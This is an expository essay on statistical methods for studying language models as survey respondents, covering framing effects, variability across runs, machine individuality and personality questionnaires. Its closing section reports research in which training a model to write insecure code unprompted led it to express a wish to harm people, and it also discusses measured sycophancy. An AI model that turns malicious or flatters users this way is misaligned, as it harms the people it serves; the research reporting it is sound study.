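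Their best-known claim, that variation was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups, is about the spread of correlations. Speelman and McGann (2020), in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, take it to mean that individuals were much more variable than the samples they belonged to. For worry and depressed mood, the standard deviation was 0.22 among the 78 within-person correlations and 0.08 among the 78 correlations across people. The correlations across people all came from the same 78 people at different moments, so they were bound to be similar. We can therefore learn little from the ratio of the two spreads about how much anyone's answers varied.

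With about 130 answers per person, chance alone would give a spread of roughly 0.07, well below the observed 0.22. The observed spread hardly changed when Fisher and colleagues removed the carry-over from one survey to the next. So worry and low mood do seem to be tightly linked in some people and almost unrelated in others.

Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, objected that researchers can sometimes draw conclusions about individuals without full ergodicity. They may find that group and individual results agree after accounting for differences between people or changes over time. Random assignment also lets an experimenter estimate a treatment's average effect on individuals, even very different ones, provided the effect is stable over time. A between-subjects framing experiment can therefore estimate the average effect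 of the wording without identifying who would switch.

Correlations from an ordinary survey have no such protection, and psychologists use them to define much of what they measure. The "Big Five" personality traits, for example, come from correlations across people. *Person, Population, Mechanism* (Lundh, 2023) describes a study by Molenaar and Campbell that analysed individuals' repeated answers to a Big Five questionnaire. Each person's answers formed two, three or four factors, and how these factors grouped the questions varied from person to person.

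This creates a problem for the joint-answer test. Suppose a model answers questions about worry and depressed mood in many conversations, and the correlation across conversations is 0.40. That is much too weak if each conversation stands for a different person, since the correlation between people is 0.71, but it is an exact match if each conversation stands for another occasion in one person's life. Most surveys question each person only once, so they supply only the correlation between people. The correlation within one person is also a weak standard when it ranges from −0.11 to 0.89 across individuals, because almost any positive correlation would match somebody's.

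### When runs count as separate evidence

The same distinction affects what many runs can establish. *From Prompts to Constructs* gives the example of a researcher who collects 1,000 answers from one model at temperature 1 and analyses them as 1,000 participants. If 60% of the answers are yes, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is far too small for a claim about language models in general.

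Suppose that different models' rates of yes answers have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A thousand runs of one model would then estimate the average rate across models about as well as running 11 different models once each. Spreading the same 1,000 runs over ten models would do about as well as running 97 different models once each.

Lin recommends choosing the unit of analysis to match the study's claim. If a study compares models and runs each one 20 times, the researcher can average each model's 20 answers into one observation. With fewer than about five models, he advises treating the results as a description of those models only. Statistical methods that keep every answer and account for which model gave it can also work, but he suggests using at least 20 models to get stable estimates.

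Researchers can count each run as a separate observation when the claim is about how one model behaves under fixed conditions. Lin's example is reliability testing, which measures how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Each fresh session is then a separate trial. The same reasoning applies to a framing experiment on a single model, where 120 runs per wording are enough to conclude that the wording changed this model's probabilities on those scenarios. If a session contains several questions, it still counts as one trial, because the answers within it influence one another.

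Giving a model different personas doesn't by itself make it a good substitute for a varied population. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) rates a model's survey estimates by the number of real respondents who would give an equally accurate result. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were worth 23 respondents when it was asked directly for the percentages and 22 when the answers of sixteen personas were averaged. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 20 and 16. Combining four leading models raised the figure only to 27.0, from 26.5 for the best one alone, because their errors were strongly correlated.

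*From Prompts to Constructs* reports that simulated participants reproduced several classic experiments but not the "wisdom of crowds". Human crowds do better because people's errors are partly independent and tend to cancel out. The paper concludes that models are neither individual participants nor populations of independently varying people, so researchers must justify the statistical assumptions they borrow from either case.

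### Circular choices from consistent contributors

The example of three consistent people whose majority preference is circular goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, in 1785. Written as yes-or-no questions, their votes look like this:

| Ranking, best first | Prefers A to B | Prefers B to C | Prefers C to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | Yes | No | Yes |
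| Share saying yes | Two thirds | Two thirds | Two thirds |

Anyone who mistook this majority's choices for one person's would call that person irrational. For this reason, *The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research* (2017) criticises the common method of comparing what most people choose in each problem with the preferences a theory predicts. Replication doesn't help, because a new sample with the same mix of rankings would produce the same circular preferences.

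A researcher who gives a model the three comparisons in separate conversations might find the same two-thirds preference in each. The model might be choosing afresh every time, or each conversation might follow one of the three consistent rankings, picked at random. Asking for all three comparisons in each conversation would distinguish these explanations. Circular preferences would appear in none of the conversations if each followed a consistent ranking, but in a third of them if every answer were an independent draw (8 in 27 in the majority's direction and 1 in 27 in reverse). A model that followed a randomly picked ranking in each conversation would be coherent within conversations but have no single ranking across them.

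Sometimes the pooled percentages alone are enough to show that some contributors are inconsistent. Each ranking in the table has exactly two yeses, and no consistent ranking can have three. So if every contributor is consistent, the three shares add up to at most 200%. If each share were 70%, the total would be 210%, and at least 10% of the contributors would have to be circular.

A group of people who each choose consistently can't produce a framing effect, as long as each wording reaches roughly the same mix of them. That condition may fail for a language model. The wording is in the prompt before the model begins to answer, so it could change which of several consistent points of view the model adopts. For example, "400 people will die" might make a risk-taking point of view more likely, even if each point of view would lead to the same choice under either wording.

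There is some evidence that small changes to a prompt can alter much of what a model assumes. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia that raised a product's price from $5 to $8. The model answered as if the whole market had changed, including competitors' prices, and at first its simulated customers became more likely to buy as the price rose.

Researchers can test this explanation in a way that is impossible with people. They can have a model answer a series of other questions, save the conversation, and continue it many times from the same point, using the gain wording in half the runs and the loss wording in the other half. The earlier answers would keep the model's point of view the same, at least to the extent that they express it. If the framing effect disappeared, the wording had probably been changing which simulated person answered. If the effect remained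 about as large, the inconsistency would be within the individual conversation.

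## Framing effects in language models and their spread across runs

A person can see the disease problem for the first time only once, but a language model starts afresh in every new session. A researcher can therefore give the same model both wordings repeatedly and measure its framing effect directly, without the percentages reflecting an unknown mix of types of respondent. Precision depends only on the number of runs. With 120 runs per wording, the margin of error on the difference is at most about 13 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about 4.

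### Six models with and without more information

Chandramouli and Gernand used this approach in November 2026, with six models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured framing effects of 27 to 79 points when models saw only the scenario, and also tested whether the effect shrinks when a model can read more before choosing. Each scenario came with seven information cards on topics such as cost, timing, reliability and the worst case, and each card gave one line about each option. A model saw the names of the cards and could read up to two, three or four of them before choosing. The study took 11,519 runs.

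The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model took the sure option, first under gain wording and then under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 / 38 | 100 / 89 | 100 / 96 |
| GPT-4o | 100 / 59 | 99 / 84 | 100 / 94 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 / 28 | 98 / 97 | 100 / 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 / 70 | 98 / 81 | 98 / 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 / 5 | 99 / 55 | 99 / 68 |
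| GPT-4o-mini | 83 / 23 | 96 / 60 | 100 / 34 |

All six effects were smaller with two cards than with none, but GPT-4o-mini's effect was larger with four cards (66 points) than with none (60). Chandramouli and Gernand had decided before most of the runs that an effect under 10 points would matter little in practice. Only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit had effects clearly below that.

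These results do not show that information protects models from framing. Most of the cards count against the gamble, and with three or four cards the models opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs. A model that gambled under the loss wording would then have new reasons to take the sure option, even if the wording affected it as much as before. The runs without cards also used a simpler prompt, so part of the first drop may come from the change in format.

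The same study included 198 students, who read the original scenarios and could open up to four cards. Those who opened none or one took the sure option in 69% of decisions under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. When students opened more, there was no clear difference between the wordings. However, every student answered two gain-worded scenarios first (the outbreak and the reserve fund) and two loss-worded ones afterwards (the storm and the wildfire), so the topic and order changed along with the wording. This makes the students' results a poor basis for judging the size of the models' framing effects. The students' disagreement is more informative, since at least 30% of their decisions went against the majority under either wording, however many cards they opened. Four of the six models, by contrast, took the sure option in 97% to 100% of gain-worded runs even without cards.

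### Eighty-two models and a voting dilemma

In March 2026, Wang and Zhang reported a still larger average shift. In their dilemma, everyone votes for A or B. A voters always survive, but B voters survive only if enough others also vote B. One wording begins with a promise that anyone who chooses A will survive, and warns that "you" will die if you vote for B and B fails. The other describes the results for everyone: if A wins, the B voters die, and if B wins, everyone survives. The 82 models voted for B in 4.3% of 1,640 runs under the first wording and 68.8% under the second.

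This result is harder to interpret than a shift on the disease problem, because the sensible vote depends on how other people will vote. Someone who wants as few deaths as possible has a reason to vote B if the result may be close, but if A is sure to win, voting B would only add their own death. Wording that stresses everyone's survival could reasonably raise the expected number of B votes. A model that changed its vote for this reason would not be treating the same option as two different ones.

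The temperature of 0.1 probably also enlarged the shift, since low temperatures exaggerate even modest preferences. Wang and Zhang expected isolation to amplify framing effects, but they had no communicating models for comparison.

### Preferences and beliefs

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared framing with other biases. They gave twelve models from 2022 to 2024 sixteen classic questions, with 100 runs of each at temperature 0.5. Six questions concerned preferences, such as loss aversion and impatience, and ten concerned beliefs, including the gambler's fallacy and a version of the Linda problem. They labelled an answer "rational" if it fitted expected utility theory and the laws of probability, "human-like" if it matched the most common human error, and "other" otherwise.

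| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Within each model family, newer and larger models tended to give more human-like answers about preferences and more rational ones about beliefs. Bini and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training on human ratings makes a model's preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power help it answer probability questions correctly. A single score for "human-like bias" can therefore hide two opposite trends.

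One of the preference questions is a framing problem. In the first part, the chooser has been given $1,000 and can take another $500 for certain or an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, the chooser has been given $2,000 and must lose $500 for certain or accept an even chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the chooser ends up with either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure option in the first part and the gamble in the second in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both parts in all 100 runs.

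Bini and colleagues put both parts in one prompt and told the model to treat them as separate. The model therefore produced its second answer with the first still in its context, which gave up the advantage of testing each part with an empty memory. They chose this design because they thought the original study had tested the same participants on both parts. Kahneman and Tversky had actually given the two parts to different groups in their 1979 paper; 84% of one group took the sure $500, and 69% of the other gambled on the loss. The "human-like" pattern therefore combines the majority answers of two groups. The labels also classify someone who gambled both times as "other", even though that person would be just as unaffected by the wording as someone who took the sure option both times.

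*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) examines how "framing" affects accuracy rather than preferences. It tested whether leading questions cause models to give wrong answers about law, medicine and finance.

### Are reasoning models immune?

Chandramouli and Gernand cite Ge and colleagues' finding that reasoning models are largely insensitive to whether a choice is worded as a gain or a loss. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro closely followed expected value, which is the sum of each possible amount multiplied by its probability. Their correlations with a perfect expected-value chooser were between 0.86 and 1, while those of the conversational models were below 0.5. In the Olmo family of open models, the difference between the reasoning and conversational versions was present after the first stage of fine-tuning, and later stages changed little.

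The gain and loss versions in this study describe different outcomes. In one pair, the gain version offers an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain gain of 3,500, and the loss version offers an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. Someone can therefore choose differently in the two versions without violating description invariance, which requires consistent choices only when the outcomes are the same.

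Ge and colleagues' measure of "frame consistency" has the same problem. Let *g* be the share of runs in which a model chooses the first option when the amounts are gains, and *l* the share when they are losses. The score is 1 minus the average size of *g* − (1 − *l*), ignoring its sign. A chooser gets full marks if its preference reverses exactly when gains become losses. For the pair above, four imaginary choosers would score as follows:

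| Chooser | Gambles with gains | Gambles with losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected value | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Avoids risk with gains, seeks it with losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Always takes the certain option | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Chooses at random, or a group split evenly | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The second chooser shows the pattern that prospect theory was developed to explain, yet still gets a perfect score. A group of people who disagree evenly also gets a perfect score. Ge and colleagues were surprised that their 360 human subjects seemed much less affected by framing than the conversational models, but any nearly evenly split group gets a high score, whatever its members are like.

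The study does show that reasoning models calculate expected values for both gains and losses. This should protect them from rewording when one option is better on average, as in all three of the study's pairs. In the disease problem, however, both options save 200 people on average, so expected value doesn't favor either one and the wording could still affect the choice. Chandramouli and Gernand used the same tie in their exact-chance scenarios, but they tested only models that answered directly. These two studies therefore leave open whether reasoning models show the classic framing effect.

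### How much answers vary between runs

In several experiments, a model's answers hardly varied between runs. Suri and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, how a doctor would rate a medicine from 1 to 7. In one wording, 70 of 100 patients had improved, and in the other, 30 of 100 had not. ChatGPT gave a 5 in all 11 runs with the first wording and a 4 in all 11 with the second. Two groups of people averaged 5.2 and 4.6 respectively, and the reported margins of error imply that individual ratings had standard deviations of about 0.6 and 0.8.

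Eleven runs are too few to establish that a model never varies. A model that gave a different rating 20% of the time would still give the same rating in all 11 runs about 9% of the time. The same model varied a lot on another task. Suri and colleagues had it think of a random number, either between 10 and 20 or between 100 and 200, and then estimate how many books a bartender owned. Across 30 runs, the estimates had standard deviations of about 19 with the low numbers and 50 with the high ones, compared with 20 and 54 across people. In each run, the model first produced its own random number, which influenced its estimate, so the task itself created differences between runs.

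A much larger early study, *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023), ran 14 psychology studies on a version of GPT-3.5, with about 1,000 runs each at temperature 1. In six of the studies, the model gave the same answer to a central question in nearly every run, which made the planned analysis impossible. The researchers called this the "correct answer" effect because the model answered questions of taste and morality as if they had one right answer.

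One of the six was a framing problem from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper. A shopper is buying a cheap item and an expensive one, and can save money by going to a more distant branch. The saving is the same in both versions, but it applies to the cheap item in one and the expensive item in the other. In the original study, 68% of people said they would make the trip to save on the cheap item and 29% to save on the expensive one. In a replication with more than 7,000 people, the figures were 49% and 32%. GPT-3.5 chose to make the trip in all 520 runs of both versions. So a model whose answers never vary may show a complete framing effect, as with the medicine, or none.

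Nearly unanimous answers could also be unstable. When Park and colleagues asked about political views, the model answered "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of runs. When they reversed the order of the options, it answered "strongly liberal" in 99.3%. In both cases it nearly always picked the last option.

Raising a model's temperature doesn't necessarily make its answers more varied. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on sentences such as "Mike can bake a cake" with "even" or "only" added, asking it to rate the person's ability from 1 to 5. The study tests how small words change meaning and involves no choice between gains and losses. The model rated 60 sentences 20 times on each of four layouts of the scale, for 4,800 answers. It gave every "only" sentence a 5 in every run, while 108 people gave these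 sentences an average of 4.31. On a subset of the sentences, its answers remained highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. To give the same answer 95% of the time at temperature 2, a model must give that answer a probability of about 99.7% at temperature 1, so the other answers had almost no probability to begin with.

Brousse and Radpour conclude that differences between runs are noise around one fixed judgment, while differences between people reflect how individuals interpret the sentence. Their results are consistent with this, but they tested only one model on one kind of question.

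Cohen's *d*, which psychologists often use to compare biases, is misleading when runs barely vary. It is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. In one of Park and colleagues' studies, people judged an expensive scarf to be a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even though the coat cost more. The human *d* was 0.78 and the model's was 9.25, but much of a gap like that can come from a very small spread in the model's answers. ChatGPT's ratings of the medicine moved by only one point, but their spread was zero, so *d* would be infinite.

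### What an all-or-nothing switch resembles

Suppose a model takes the sure option in every run under the gain wording and the gamble in every run under the loss wording. A group of people would produce this result only if every member switched from the sure option to the gamble when the wording changed. No human sample discussed so far comes close. Even in 1981, when the effect was unusually large, 72% chose the sure option under the gain wording and 22% chose it under the loss wording. The model's choices are much more like those of one person who takes the sure option when the problem mentions lives saved and gambles when it mentions deaths. Even that person would be more regular than most, because people who answer many such pairs of problems usually change their choice on only some of them.

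Several of the results above have this form, including ChatGPT's ratings of the medicine and the answers that three of Bini and colleagues' models gave to the framing problem. In Wang and Zhang's study, the three Mistral models never voted for B in 60 runs under the first wording and always did in 60 runs under the second. The 14 Claude models produced 210 votes for A and none for B under the first wording, and 200 for B and none for A under the second. Their remaining replies chose neither. The low temperature may have turned some modest leanings into unanimous votes.

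Other models' answers did vary between runs. Wang and Zhang ran each model 20 times per wording, so the DeepSeek family's total of B answers would have been a multiple of 20 if each of its three models had always given the same answer to the same wording. The totals were 15 under one wording and 21 under the other, so at least one model gave mixed answers under each. If all 15 B answers came from a single model, it must have had almost no preference between the options, because a 15–5 split at temperature 0.1 corresponds to about 53% against 47% at temperature 1.

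In Chandramouli and Gernand's tests at temperature 1, GPT-4.1 without cards took the sure option in 100% of gain-worded runs and 38% of loss-worded runs. In a group of people, this would mean that 62% changed their choice with the wording and 38% took the sure option either way. For a single model, the 38% could come from chance in each run or from fixed answers that differ between the four scenarios. Fixed answers alone would give 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so the model's answers must have varied between runs on at least one scenario.

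In one such scenario, the outbreak described in terms of deaths, the reported percentages imply that GPT-4.1 took the sure option in about 17 of 30 runs when it could open two cards. A fixed judgment with a little noise would not produce such an even split. The model was close to undecided under this wording, but it took the sure option every time when the same outbreak was described in terms of lives saved.

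However, an even split may not be random. The software shuffled the order of the options in every run, and different runs could open different cards. A model that always picked the first option would therefore seem evenly divided between safety and risk. Ge and colleagues found that the order of the options strongly influenced conversational models, and the political question in Park and colleagues' study is an extreme case. If Park and colleagues had shuffled the answers, their sample would have been about half strong conservatives and half strong liberals, even though the model almost never varied under either order. To measure how much a model varies, a researcher has to repeat the same prompt and analyse each order separately.

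A model whose answers vary between runs is therefore most like one undecided person whose chance of gambling depends on the wording. It differs from a sample of people because nothing lasting distinguishes the runs in which it gambled from the runs in which it didn't, whereas a person who gambled would probably lean towards gambling again tomorrow.

### Whether models follow a reported majority

An all-or-nothing switch could also come from what a model has learned about groups. Suppose its training text contains the 1981 result for the disease problem, in which 72% of people chose the sure option under one wording and 22% did under the other. If the model always gives the majority's answer to each wording, those rates become 100% and 0%. Its choices would look like those of one strongly framed person, even though they came from group results.

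Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether models follow a majority when the prompt reports one. They described six bets on a coin toss, each with a possible gain of $6 and a possible loss of between $2 and $7. They then told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B about an invented experiment and asked which bets the model would accept, with 100 sessions per condition. The invented results came in two versions:

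| Possible loss | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 | $7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious group: share accepting | 60% | 50% | 45% | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| Daring group: share accepting | 100% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 65% | 40% |

A loss-aversion score summarises each session's cut-off. A session that accepted losses up to $3 and refused larger ones would score 1.75, and one that accepted losses up to $6 would score 0.93. If an even split counts as accepting, these are the scores a model would get by following the majority of the cautious group and the daring group, respectively, on every bet. Qwen matched them almost exactly, averaging 1.74 after reading about the cautious group and 0.93 to 0.94 after reading about the daring one. GPT-4o moved in the same direction but less far, averaging about 1.24 and 1.07. Neither model's response depended much on whether the invented experiment had 43 participants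 or 10,583.

In the cautious group, 50% of people accepted the $3 bet and 45% accepted the $4 bet. If each person has a single cut-off, only 5% would accept the first and refuse the second, as Qwen apparently did. In the daring group, the majority's pattern fits 25% of people. Qwen's sessions therefore do not resemble a sample of the people described, or even a typical member of the cautious group.

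Models don't always follow a reported preference. In another of Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments, the prompt said that people preferred one of two currencies of equal value. This preference decided the choice in only 37.5% of sessions when following it didn't lower the expected payoff, and in 17% when following it halved the payoff.

These experiments put the human result in the prompt, so they don't show that results in the training data have the same effect. Some indirect evidence suggests that they might. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read cards, nearly all of their remaining framing effect came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths, the scenario closest to the famous disease problem. Excluding the outbreak scenario, their effects with cards were 3 points or less. Chandramouli and Gernand point out that the mention of deaths could explain this just as well as familiarity. The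 shopping problem, from the same 1981 paper as the disease problem, is evidence against copying as a general explanation. Most people in that paper refused the trip when the saving was on the expensive item, but GPT-3.5 made the trip every time.

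## Whether a model has a stable profile of its own

For a model to count as an individual, some of its answers must differ from the common answer. If ten language models all took the sure option under the gain wording and the gamble under the loss wording in every run, each model's choices would be stable, but nobody could tell the models apart by them. The differences must also recur when a researcher repeats the question, or they are only noise. Finally, they must be specific to the question. A model that rates everything a point higher than other models do has a habit of answering high, which reveals little about how it judges any particular thing.

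### Ten models and 107,000 words

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for such departures in ratings of single words. They had ten instruction-tuned open-weight models rate 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting a word is, how concrete it is, and whether people associate it more with men or women. Each model rated the words five times on every scale, in separate sessions at temperature 1, for a total of 74.9 million ratings.

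Their formula starts from the average of all ratings on a scale and splits each rating's distance from that average into four parts. The table applies it to an imaginary rating of the word "nurse", on a scale from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine).

| Part | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | All models' ratings of all words | 4.0 |
| Word | How far models in general place this word from the average | −1.5 |
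| Model | How much higher or lower this model rates words in general | +0.3 |
| Model and word | How far this model's usual rating of this word is from what the rows above predict | −0.8 |
| Noise | How far this run is from the model's usual rating | +1.0 |
| Rating | The sum | 3.0 |

Only the model-and-word part counts as individuality. On average it made up 16.9% of the variance in the ratings, while agreement about the words made up 32.1%, and general habits and noise made up the remaining 51%. The model-and-word part was largest for the masculine–feminine scale (34.0%) and smallest for how positive or negative a word is (4.8%). To check that the method wasn't finding individuality where there was none, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated ratings without any model-and-word part. When they analyzed these ratings the same way, they attributed less than 0.04% of the variance to that part.

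The departures also formed a pattern. Kriegmair and Wulff used a model's departures on 13 of the scales to predict its departures on the remaining one, then repeated this with other models' departures. The model's own departures explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of the variation as other models' did. This ratio doesn't measure how accurate the predictions were, since explaining 2% of the variation instead of 1% would also give a ratio of two.

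The formula accounts only for habits that add a fixed amount to every rating. A model might instead exaggerate, rating high words higher and low words lower than other models do, and the formula would count this general habit as individuality. But exaggeration probably can't explain the whole result, because it would produce much the same pattern of departures in every model, so other models' departures would predict nearly as well as the model's own.

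The five repetitions also used the same prompt. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the departures persist when words appear in context, and whether they predict anything else a model does. Rewriting the scenarios changed the framing effect of one of Chandramouli and Gernand's models by 50 points. A difference in decision bias between two models on a single phrasing may therefore not hold for other phrasings.

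### Personality questionnaires and the habit of answering high or low

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, although Wulff worked on both studies. They gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item Big Five personality questionnaire and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people.

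The questionnaire includes statements that point in opposite directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while someone who picks high numbers regardless of content would agree with both. On a scale from 1 to 5, half the difference between a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of statement gives the trait, measured from the middle of the scale. The mean of the two averages, minus 3, gives the habit of picking high numbers. A respondent who averages 4 on the anxious statements and 2 on the calm ones is one point above the middle in anxiety and doesn't have the habit. One who averages 4 on both is in the middle in anxiety and scores one point for the habit.

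Among people, higher answers to one kind of statement went with lower answers to the other, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits. Among models, the correlations ran from +0.61 to +0.81. Meyer and colleagues calculate from these correlations that the habit accounts for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of the differences between models. Without the five models that each gave the same number to all 300 statements, the models' correlations imply a share of about 78% to 87%.

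The habit was weaker in proprietary models, the most capable in the study, than in open-weight ones. Across the questionnaires and tasks with statements or choices of both kinds, its average size was 0.23 in the proprietary models and 0.48 in the open-weight ones. It was 0.09 in the average human profile, but that profile averages over many people, whose individual habits partly cancel out.

This habit can look like a coherent personality. Meyer and colleagues used 29 scales and tasks, 24 of them about risk-taking. When all or nearly all the items pointed in the same direction, the models' Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a real trait. When the items were balanced between the two directions, alpha fell to around zero or below.

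Choices between gambles can mislead in the same way. If option B is always the risky one, a model that tends to pick B looks like a risk-taker. Meyer and colleagues included problems with the risky option in each position, but in one task it was in one position for gains and the other for losses. Someone who avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses, as prospect theory predicts, would keep picking the same position, so a real decision bias would look like a preference for A or B.

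### How both results can hold

Meyer and colleagues average a model's answers to dozens of statements, so its unusual reactions to single statements mostly cancel out. Suppose one model consistently reports worrying about deadlines but not about health, and another consistently reports the reverse. They may have the same anxiety score, but their two patterns of answers would count as individuality under Kriegmair and Wulff's method.

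The formula in the personality study has terms for trait, habit and noise, but none for one model's reaction to one statement, so the noise term includes those reactions. Because Meyer and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, most of the noise must be differences between statements and the models' particular reactions to them.

The percentages also measure different things. The 81% to 90% is a share of the differences between models' average scores, whereas the 16.9% is a share of the variance in single ratings, much of which comes from the words themselves. The personality study's main open-weight sample also consisted mostly of smaller models, with a median size of 7.5 billion parameters, whereas Kriegmair and Wulff's smallest model had 14 billion.

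A model can therefore have recognisable quirks without differing much from other models in broad traits. So a single score for "risk-taking" or "susceptibility to framing" may hide a real pattern across problems, or it may mainly reflect a preference for one answer position.

### Repeating the same test

Psychologists usually test whether a trait is stable by measuring the same people twice. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people seven versions of two personality questionnaires, then repeated them two weeks later. Correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.93. They also ran four models 100 times on each version and calculated the variance of each model's scores, which ranged from about 1 to 15. They concluded that the models were much less stable than people.

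The two measures can't support that comparison. A correlation between repeated tests depends on how much each person's score moves and how much people in the group differ from one another, while the variance for one model doesn't depend on other models. Wang and colleagues state that the variance for individual people approached zero, but correlations as low as 0.72 mean that people's scores moved too.

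Their figures do allow a closer comparison. If a group takes a test twice, the expected correlation between the two sets of scores is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between members. The reported averages and variances are enough to calculate this share for the four models. The table uses scores from the original version of the Big Five questionnaire.

| Trait | People, two weeks apart | The four models, expected between runs |
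|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Neuroticism | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Openness | 0.86 | 0.87 |

On this measure, the models were about as stable as the people. But four models are a tiny sample, and most of the variation is between two small models with scores near the middle and two large ones with more extreme scores. With only the two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, the expected correlation would drop to about 0.16 for agreeableness and zero for neuroticism. Each had a stable profile, with scores that barely changed between runs, but the two profiles were nearly the same. On scales from 12 to 60, both models averaged 57 or 58 for agreeableness, 55 or 56 for conscientiousness and 18 for neuroticism.

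A model's scores can be stable across runs and still change when the questions are reworded. GPT-4o's conscientiousness score averaged 55.1 on the original questionnaire and 48.7 on one of the reworded versions. The difference is more than three times the standard deviation across runs of either version.

### Whether models do what they report

A profile would be more useful if it predicted behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether profiles do this, using 11 models and four tasks. The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, giving in to others' opinions (sycophancy), the reliability of a model's stated confidence (honesty), and stereotyped associations (implicit bias). Before each task, the models answered questions about either their general personality or their attitudes and intentions in that task. In people, intentions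 towards a specific behaviour have a correlation of about 0.47 with that behaviour, compared with about 0.20 at most for broad traits.

The researchers ran each model in 54 conditions, varying the temperature, the random seed, the general instructions and the policy that the questions described (such as avoiding losses or seeking gains). They checked whether a model's behaviour changed along with its reports. The Big Five scores barely predicted behaviour. The table shows the correlations for the more specific questions, using the attitude score for honesty and the intention score for the other tasks. It also shows how well each behaviour repeated across sessions.

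| Task | Report and behaviour, same session | Report and behaviour, separate sessions | Same behaviour in both sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour disappeared when the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt a policy after answering questions about it, without being told to, so the questionnaire had partly produced the behaviour it seemed to predict. The models' reports about sycophancy were fairly consistent across sessions (0.59), so the link disappeared because their behaviour changed.

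Implicit bias was the most repeatable behaviour, but stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. In the card game, the closest of the four tasks to a framing problem, the models' stated intentions predicted their behaviour poorly even in the same session. Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B had clearly positive correlations between self-reports and behaviour when the two were measured in separate sessions.

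Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 different personas. This generally made the models' self-reports more consistent across sessions, but it did not create a link between self-reports and behaviour in any of the nine models that lacked one. Asking a model to describe its risk attitude therefore cannot replace observing the choices it makes.

### What the profile belongs to

These studies report their results under a model's name, but a name such as GPT-4o covers several things that might have a profile. The profile could belong to the trained network (the parameters that stay the same in every session), the assistant character that users normally meet, or a single conversation.

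In 2023, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds proposed treating a language model's side of a dialogue as role play. A network trained to predict text can continue the speech of a doctor, a villain or an assistant, and on this account the apparent beliefs and goals belong to the character. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that this seems to leave no individual, because the network is unlike an agent and the characters are temporary.

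In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a base model learns to simulate many people and fictional characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code without being asked, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security flaws into other people's code is more likely to be malicious. The model did not change in this broad way when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, since following such a request is not a sign of malice.

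Marks and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but not on any demonstrations of this behaviour. When the researchers told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and whether the network has any aims of its own.

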